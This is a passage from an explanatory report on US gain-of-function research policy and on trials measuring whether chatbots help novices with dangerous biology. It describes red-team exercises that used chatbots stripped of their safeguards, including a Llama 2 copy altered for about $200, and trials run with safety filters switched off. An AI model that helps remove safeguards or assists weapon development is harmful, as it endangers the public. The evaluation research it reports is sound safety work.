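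The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. First, the work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
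- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses to farming and trade. Many ordinary studies of disease involve one of the seven outcomes, so whether the rules cover a study depends largely on how officials interpret this second condition.

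The first outcome also covers mirror organisms, microbes that would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has made one. Huxiu reports that some scientists fear such a microbe could threaten all life on Earth, while others think a ban is premature. This part of the policy therefore rests on a theoretical argument, not a risk demonstration.

Research that only might meet the definition can still receive money after a review. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires a review when there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. It does not define "substantial risk", so the line between the two categories is hard to place. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the benefits of developing treatments and vaccines against the possible harm, although the opening passage describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance".

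A single independent body will conduct the reviews for all agencies, normally within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their names will be public. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work, Huxiu reports. This addresses a complaint about the bird flu review, in which the NIH institute that had funded the experiments took part in the discussion. But the agencies will set up the new body, which will only make recommendations to them. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* had argued for an independent commission with final authority over grants, an idea that senators from both parties have put into a bill.

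Researchers who break the rules, or their institutions, can immediately lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance material to federal payment under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a lawsuit. A scientist who gets an unexpected dangerous result must stop work and tell the funding agency within 24 hours, and the penalties also cover failing to recognise and report such a result.

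The ban does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report relevant privately funded work every year, and the government encourages but does not require other institutions to adopt similar oversight. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, stays legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the designed agent. The White House will also convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap.

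### The government's case and its critics

In a press release, HHS argued that the new approach is based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. This is a good argument, because a list cannot include a virus that nobody has discovered, and no list in 2019 could have included the one that causes Covid-19. The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the policy would replace "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". Officials also stress that it still allows work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

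Lipsitch disputes the word "clear". He cautiously welcomed Trump's order in 2025, but a year later he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that "the error bars" for how officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive." His criticism carries particular weight because he wants tighter control and had praised the 2024 rules for being specific. He agrees with the government about the danger but objects that neither scientists nor reviewers can tell in advance which research officials will allow.

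Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Little public evidence supports her claim about intent, and officials deny it. Her worry about the effect is better supported. According to Huxiu, she pointed out that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. Under a rule that punishes people for missing an unexpected danger, a cautious university may discourage harmless projects that come close to any of the seven outcomes. The tuberculosis pauses show that officials have already read similar wording broadly, but those decisions came before the creation of the review body, which may interpret the rules more narrowly.

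The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) raised a different objection. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Better facilities would reduce the chance of an accident but would do less to prevent deliberate misuse of published results, the problem that had divided the biosecurity board in 2012.

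The release came while Covid-19 was still a political issue. On 29 July, the day after the release, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci about his handling of the pandemic. He repeatedly invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). His refusal to answer is not evidence for either account of the virus's origin.

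### Guidance since July

How strict the policy is will depend on instructions that agencies still have to write. One passage sets their deadline at 17 November 2026, 120 days from 20 July, while another sets it at 16 January 2027, after 180 days. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October.

On 16 November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list of new federal requirements, still listed NIH's guidance under the policy as a future change. NIH had issued a draft biosafety policy in August and instructions on screening DNA orders in November, but both are separate from the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then, the 40 projects remain paused, including the tuberculosis studies that NIH stopped in 2025.

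## The 2023 claim that chatbots could help cause a pandemic

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at MIT and the AI company Anthropic warned that chatbots could help people without scientific training obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The warning reached Washington while biosecurity officials were still arguing about laboratories. Three pieces of evidence supported it that year, but none compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet.

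### The evidence of 2023

The first was a classroom exercise at MIT, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students and instructors without a scientific background split into three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer, several chatbots including GPT-4, and an hour to find out how someone might choose and obtain an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested hiring outside help for the difficult steps. They told all three groups about the bird flu viruses from the 2011 ferret experiments, which were also disputed.

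Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. But they also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one, and that this was a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, but no group worked with search engines alone.

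In October an overlapping team studied models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter the model. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and be open about their aims. The participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 about how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, which the researchers had chosen because existing immunity makes it unlikely to spread today. One version had its usual safeguards, and the other had been altered by other developers to remove them. The standard version almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours available, although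 one person came very close.

This exercise compared Meta's original model with a version whose safeguards had been removed. The comparison is good evidence that safeguards on a downloadable model don't stop people who are willing to remove them. Removing them had cost about $200, while Meta had spent millions of dollars training the original. But everyone in the exercise could use both models and search the web, so it did not measure uplift, the help a model adds beyond what people could find without it.

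Anthropic presented its evidence to the most influential audience but gave the least detail. On 25 July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI could supply the harder steps in causing biological harm, which require knowledge that people cannot find "on Google or in textbooks". He said that the systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that systems available in two to three years could fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

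Amodei offered senators a private briefing but did not publicly describe the method, the number of participants or any control group. His remark about Google implied that chatbots offered help beyond what people could find on the internet, but outsiders had no way to check this.

### What the October 2023 order took up

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their largest models, including how they protected those models and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the government issued testing standards, companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons.

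The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The order also commissioned two studies of how AI might increase biological risk and started a public consultation on downloadable models. It told agencies to require scientists who receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences.

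The order's biological provisions cite no study, so the link between the 2023 evidence and these rules is only inferred. The closest thing to a documented connection is Amodei's written testimony that Anthropic had recently briefed US officials and outside research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Some officials had therefore heard the company's findings at least three months before the order, but this does not show that the findings changed what the order said. A U.S. Senate (2024) letter later said the order had "echoed the concern over catastrophic risk", which is evidence of a shared worry but not of its source.

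Concerns about chatbots and pandemics also reached the White House by other routes. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023, before the MIT paper appeared. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* attributes influence to a network of donors and policy staff. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

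The 2023 evidence bears most directly on the reporting rule for large general-purpose models. The lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, covered biological design tools. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes these tools, which might help someone engineer a new pathogen, from chatbots, which might help someone gather information and plan. The MIT exercises and the controlled studies that followed tested chatbots, so neither the original claim nor later criticism of it had much bearing on the lower threshold.

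Soice and colleagues recommended DNA screening, but CSET notes that experts had already been calling for it for nearly two decades. The worry about AI probably gave officials an occasion to adopt an old proposal. CSET also points out that a screening requirement tied to federal funding would not reach a lone attacker without a federal grant.

The biological provisions rested on weak evidence, but they are hard to call an overreaction. They mostly required reports, studies and screening, and did not stop any company from releasing a model. The studies might also have provided the comparison that the 2023 evidence lacked.

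### The controlled studies of early 2024

Two research teams published that comparison in January 2024, three months after the order. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at RAND, described *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* as a contribution to the testing that the order called for. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, usually with one member who knew biology and one who knew language models. In four scenarios, the teams played attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for an attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

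Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale, discussed their disagreements and then rescored the plans. The final measure combined biological and operational feasibility, so a plan could not do well on one alone. Plans from teams with chatbots averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan came close to being workable.

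Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023. Their evidence was thin because it came from only 12 plans. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of chatbot access, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The four teams without chatbots differed from one another by as much as 1.3 points, so differences in team makeup could easily have hidden a modest effect from the chatbots.

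Results from three extra teams suggested the same thing. Two of the teams had little experience with biology or chatbots, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans despite having a chatbot. The third, a team of chatbot specialists, produced the best plan, although fewer experts scored it and those experts skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues credited this team's biology score to diligent reading of published gain-of-function research, not to the chatbot. They suggested that the scientific literature might be the more worrying source. Published research was also the worry in the 2011 bird flu dispute.

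The result is also harder to interpret because the study tested chatbots with their safeguards on, while Gopal and colleagues had been worried about models without them. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) addressed that problem. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat from the first idea to release.

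Outside specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

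### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

The dispute over this study was about how strong the evidence had to be before the company called a difference significant. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, meaning a difference at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. A team that runs 20 tests of useless tools should therefore expect about one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so a team running ten tests needs a p-value below 0.005 on each.

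OpenAI tested several outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, so it corrected for multiple comparisons. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI was wrong to apply the correction. He wrote that it is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had set out to answer one obvious question, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. In his view, the company had accidentally understated the danger of its own product.

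Marcus was right about the main question, but some of his other evidence was weaker. He noted that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one of 25 without it, a fourfold difference. With numbers that small, a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would occur about one time in six if the model made no difference. He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

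OpenAI had also used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and so make it easier to reach significance. The most reasonable reading is that an unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped experts a little with written questions, and that the students' result was inconclusive. Significance tests could not show whether a gain of 0.88 points mattered. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how much extra information would be dangerous, and warned that in this field missing a real effect could do much more harm than a false alarm.

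Mouton and colleagues scored plans, and OpenAI scored written answers. Neither study involved laboratory work, so neither could show whether participants had the tacit knowledge to carry out what they had written. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their conclusions for this reason. RAND had announced that chatbots did not increase the risk of a biological attack, but it had tested only planning. The limitation applies equally to the alarming reading of OpenAI's data, because writing a better answer does not show that a participant could produce a virus.

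### The internet comparison and the next models

The two controlled studies partly supported critics such as Peppin and colleagues, who faulted the MIT exercise for not comparing chatbots with the internet. Mouton and colleagues found that the chatbots' troubling answers generally matched what was readily available online. OpenAI found more dangerous material online than it had expected, and suggested that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to hold attackers back. RAND also counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

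Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that a chatbot helps by saving people from searching through many pages and by explaining difficult material, not by revealing secrets, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. The early studies did not support this argument, though it is a reasonable account of why people use chatbots at all. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did not make participants faster or make the tasks seem easier to them. Some of RAND's teams said that their chatbot saved time, while others said that checking its answers slowed them down.

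A second reply was that later models would be stronger. Amodei's forecast concerned systems two or three years away, and Gopal and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough. Christopher Mouton, who led the RAND study, agreed that future models might be, as DailyAI reported. Studies of 2023 chatbots could not refute a forecast about 2026 or do much to confirm it. Mouton and colleagues had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful to an attacker, so their result did not show how long it would stay true.

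By 2025 some experts thought the forecast had come true. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argued that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons." That June, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category for biology, according to Fortune (2025). Both statements were judgments by informed people, not comparisons with a control group. Trials from 2025 on have tested the claim more directly, including the one in which novices with chatbots did no better than the control group at core laboratory tasks.

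The lack of evidence did affect one decision, on downloadable models. In July 2024, the Commerce Department agency that ran the order's consultation concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting these models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The administration that wrote the order was still in office, so a change of government cannot explain the recommendation.

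### California's SB 1047

The forecast was also central to a fight in California over SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the same computing threshold as the federal order. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to do so.

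The bill's findings included a warning that further development of AI could enable the spread of biological and other weapons, but no claim that existing chatbots had done so. The bill also made the original developer of a model responsible for many altered copies of it. The only evidence linking the bill to Gopal and colleagues is that they had proposed something similar a few months earlier. Under their proposal, developers who released their model's weights would be liable for catastrophic damage, whoever caused it, and would have to carry insurance.

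Legislators also wrote the critics' main objection into the bill. The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. To hold a developer responsible for a biological attack, the state would therefore have had to address what the model had added to other sources, a question the MIT exercise left open.

Eight California Democrats in Congress still urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing in part that it lacked a sound basis in evidence. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought it reckless to wait for proof while models were improving so quickly.

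Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and did not cite the chatbot studies in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He also asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, so the state of the evidence was part of his reasoning, though the dispute over biology in particular was not. Heavy lobbying by technology companies may also have influenced his decision.

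His later decisions suggest that he objected more to the bill's method than to the idea of catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing such risks, including the risk that their models help people make biological weapons. The MIT group's argument had reached the legislature by then. The California Assembly's website has slides from May 2025 titled *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, by Kevin Esvelt, the senior researcher on both MIT papers.

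### Why Trump revoked the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it on day one, and coupled this with a promise to stop the use of AI for censorship. RAND and OpenAI did not publish their results until the following month, which is strong evidence that the dispute over chatbots and biology was not the reason for the revocation.

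Other conservatives made the same complaint. An article in The Federalist (2024) attacked the order as part of an attempt to censor AI in the name of safety, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. These objections did not depend on whether the MIT exercise had an adequate control group.

Later events also count against the explanation that the order was revoked in a backlash over the biological evidence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research renewed the revoked order's DNA screening condition for funding. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for enforcing the condition instead of relying on institutions' own assurances. If the administration had revoked the order because it doubted the biological threat, it would have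 had little reason to restore one of the order's main biological provisions within four months and then seek to strengthen it.

The mandatory reporting rule, which was the policy most closely related to the chatbot evidence, was not reinstated in the same form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order by Trump that includes some similar tasks but relies on voluntary oversight of advanced models. The administration's general opposition to regulating AI companies is enough to explain the change.

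## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices

After President Trump revoked the 2023 order, AI companies no longer had to give the federal government the results of their biological tests. The companies now mainly decided for themselves how much biology a chatbot should explain, and to whom. In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because they could not show that their models were safe, although neither claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous. Between December 2025 and February 2026, three research teams published studies of whether chatbots help untrained people with biology, and their results seem to conflict.

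### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company's policy reserved this level for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out this risk for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 could give such help. The protections Anthropic lists for this level include software that checks conversations as they happen, later monitoring, limits on access, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model's weights.

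Part of the evidence was a small uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, notes that Anthropic's trials contributed to the stricter designation, and that earlier uplift studies had sometimes involved only eight to ten people. Like the RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024, Anthropic's trial tested only written work.

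OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company rated the product "High" for biological risk, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do so and called the rating a precaution.

This standard reverses the usual burden of proof. A company must act unless it has strong evidence of safety, even if the only evidence of danger is a small or noisy study. By 2025, strong evidence of safety was hard to find. Companies had been reassured when models scored well below experts on written biology tests, but by then the leading models beat experts on most of these tests.

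The new safeguards also had drawbacks, mainly that they might block scientists' legitimate questions. A commentary for METR by an Active Site trial co-author argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because they take months to develop and early use helps developers reduce mistaken refusals. Neither company kept its product off the market, and both could relax the filters later. It is therefore hard to call the restrictions an overreaction, even though the evidence for them was thin.

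### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, began a much more direct test on 26 June 2025, five weeks after the release of Opus 4. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology.

Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using chatbots and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the biological safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, and the staff told them what to achieve but not how.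 They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody built a dangerous virus. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

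| Task | Chatbots and internet | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

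On the main measure, the two groups differed by one person. The planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. The actual rates were lower, and the planners had recruited too few people to detect a difference between rates that low.

The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the chatbots. The chatbot group did better on four of the five, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of chatbot users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the two groups.

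Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step, and anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. If the chatbot group happened to include more persistent people, it would tend to lead throughout.

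To use more of the data, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model, which starts with a loose assumption about the size of an effect and revises it using the results. The model combined data from all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

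The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It suggests the chatbots probably helped a little but probably did not triple anyone's chances. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says that the data offer "some confidence there was not a large effect".

Participants were lukewarm about the chatbots. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users came to think the tools were helping them less, while people without chatbots became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. People who used the chatbots more were not clearly better at growing cells.

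The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board. A reassuring result would suit those companies. But the registered plan and the blind judging made it hard to bias the main result, and the researchers also published the signs that AI helped novices.

### Predictions before and after the trial

Most experts had expected chatbots to make a larger difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work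 every day forget how hard it was to learn.

The surprise changed forecasters' views about risk only modestly. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. After they learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the chatbot group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%.

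These responses seem reasonable. The trial covered one part of one route to harm, and the people surveyed treated it as relevant but far from decisive. It was also a poor basis for relaxing the companies' safeguards. The companies had acted because they could not rule out serious uplift, and they still could not after the trial, because its results were compatible with a doubling of novices' success.

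### Two studies with larger effects

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, had already tried a smaller version of the experiment. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. The participants had about three days to complete a common procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

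A gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about one time in four if AI made no difference. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference between the tools. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but its account of the two attempts adds up to two, so the gap either narrowed to one person or stayed at two.

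Romero-Severson and colleagues called the results consistent with uplift but did not claim proof. Their observations were more useful than the success rates. An earlier version of the chatbot, which could see and talk, repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team concluded that researchers should focus on how AI helps or misleads people at each stage, because studies of this kind will seldom be large enough for conventional significance tests. That is good advice for a small pilot, but policymakers would still need to know the size of the effect.

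The largest effect came from a study with no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult questions and computer exercises from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With chatbots, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who could use the internet but not AI had answered four of the sets, and novices with chatbots outscored them on three.

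Ten participants without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without chatbots. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer exercises, usually one each. Alternating helps account for differences between people, but ten is a small sample to generalise from. The comparison with experts may also make the novices look better than they were, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

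Scale AI, whose researchers led the study, said publicly that a chatbot could sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, replied that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 17%, so novices with chatbots still got most answers wrong. (Those percentages give a ratio of about 3.4, so they are probably not calculated on the same basis as the 4.16 multiple.) Both descriptions fit the data. The multiple is the better measure of how much the chatbots added, while the percentages show more clearly how competent the novices became.

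### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between the models cannot explain much of the gap. Participants in both the computer study and the Active Site trial used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although few in the computer study used Opus 4. The control groups were also broadly similar, as both could use the internet but not AI.

The studies differed mainly in what participants had to produce. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which a novice could copy from a chatbot without understanding them. Active Site scored physical results, so participants had to turn the chatbot's advice into living cells or working DNA, and mistakes in the laboratory can make even a correct procedure fail.

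On written tasks, chatbots working alone often did better than the novices using them, as in the British trial of medical advice. The novices therefore missed some of the chatbots' knowledge even before they began any lab work, and they may have had trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

The measures also differ in how they treat partial success. The Active Site trial's main result counts only participants who completed all three core tasks as successes. Suppose three unrelated tasks each have a 30% success rate, and a chatbot raises each rate to 36%. The chance of completing all three would rise from 2.7% to 4.7%, a large relative increase. But in groups of about 77 people, roughly two would finish without the chatbot and three or four with it, so one lucky participant could hide a real benefit on every task.

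The two studies are therefore compatible. As of mid-2025, chatbots greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions but had a smaller, uncertain effect on their laboratory work. The 4.16 figure is a poor guide to whether a novice can make a virus, and the 5.2% figure is an equally poor guide to what chatbots know.

### The reanalysis of one task

In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND went back to the Active Site data to find out where novices had gone wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on DNA assembly, the only task on which the chatbot group had done worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. These choices required no manual skill, so a good chatbot should have been able to help.

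Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. By that count, most of those who chose the right materials then failed in the laboratory, as would be expected if a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The new team read participants' notebooks to see which pieces they had used in their final attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a combination that could not work and four had the right pieces but the wrong method, leaving only 29 who could have succeeded.

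| People in the chatbot group | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Failed because of that choice | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The number of successes is the same in the reanalysis, but most of the failures happen earlier. Under the original coding, 44 people failed after making the right choice. In the reanalysis, 31 had already made success impossible by that point, and only 17 failed later. The team also read the participants' conversations with the chatbots, which often contained wrong advice from the models. Mistakes on a problem that people could solve at a desk may therefore explain some of the missing uplift.

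This correction convincingly describes what participants did, because notebooks are better evidence of which materials people used than a list of everything they requested. It is harder to say what participants would have done if they had received better advice.

Random assignment makes two groups similar on average before an experiment begins, but people sorted by what they did afterwards may differ in other ways. The 29 may have been more careful, persistent or knowledgeable than the 31 who chose badly, and the same qualities would have helped them in the laboratory. If so, the 41% success rate overstates how often the other 31 would have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway, and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

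By a rough calculation, if all 31 had made a workable choice, the overall success rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 32%. It would have stayed at 16% (12 of 77) if their practical skills had been too weak for any of them to succeed. If they had done as well as the 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the rate to 32% (25 of 77).

The original figure of 12 out of 56 has the same weakness, because it also covers only people selected by what they did during the trial. Random assignment supports the comparison between everyone in each group, which is 12 of 77 with chatbots and 14 of 76 without. The figures of 29 and 12 describe only the chatbot group. To learn whether chatbots caused more bad choices than internet searches did, researchers would need the same count from the internet group's notebooks.

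The reanalysis therefore weakens one argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier, but it does not show that the barrier is low. Even by the most favourable count, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed to carry it out.

### Tacit knowledge, weak models or the wrong people

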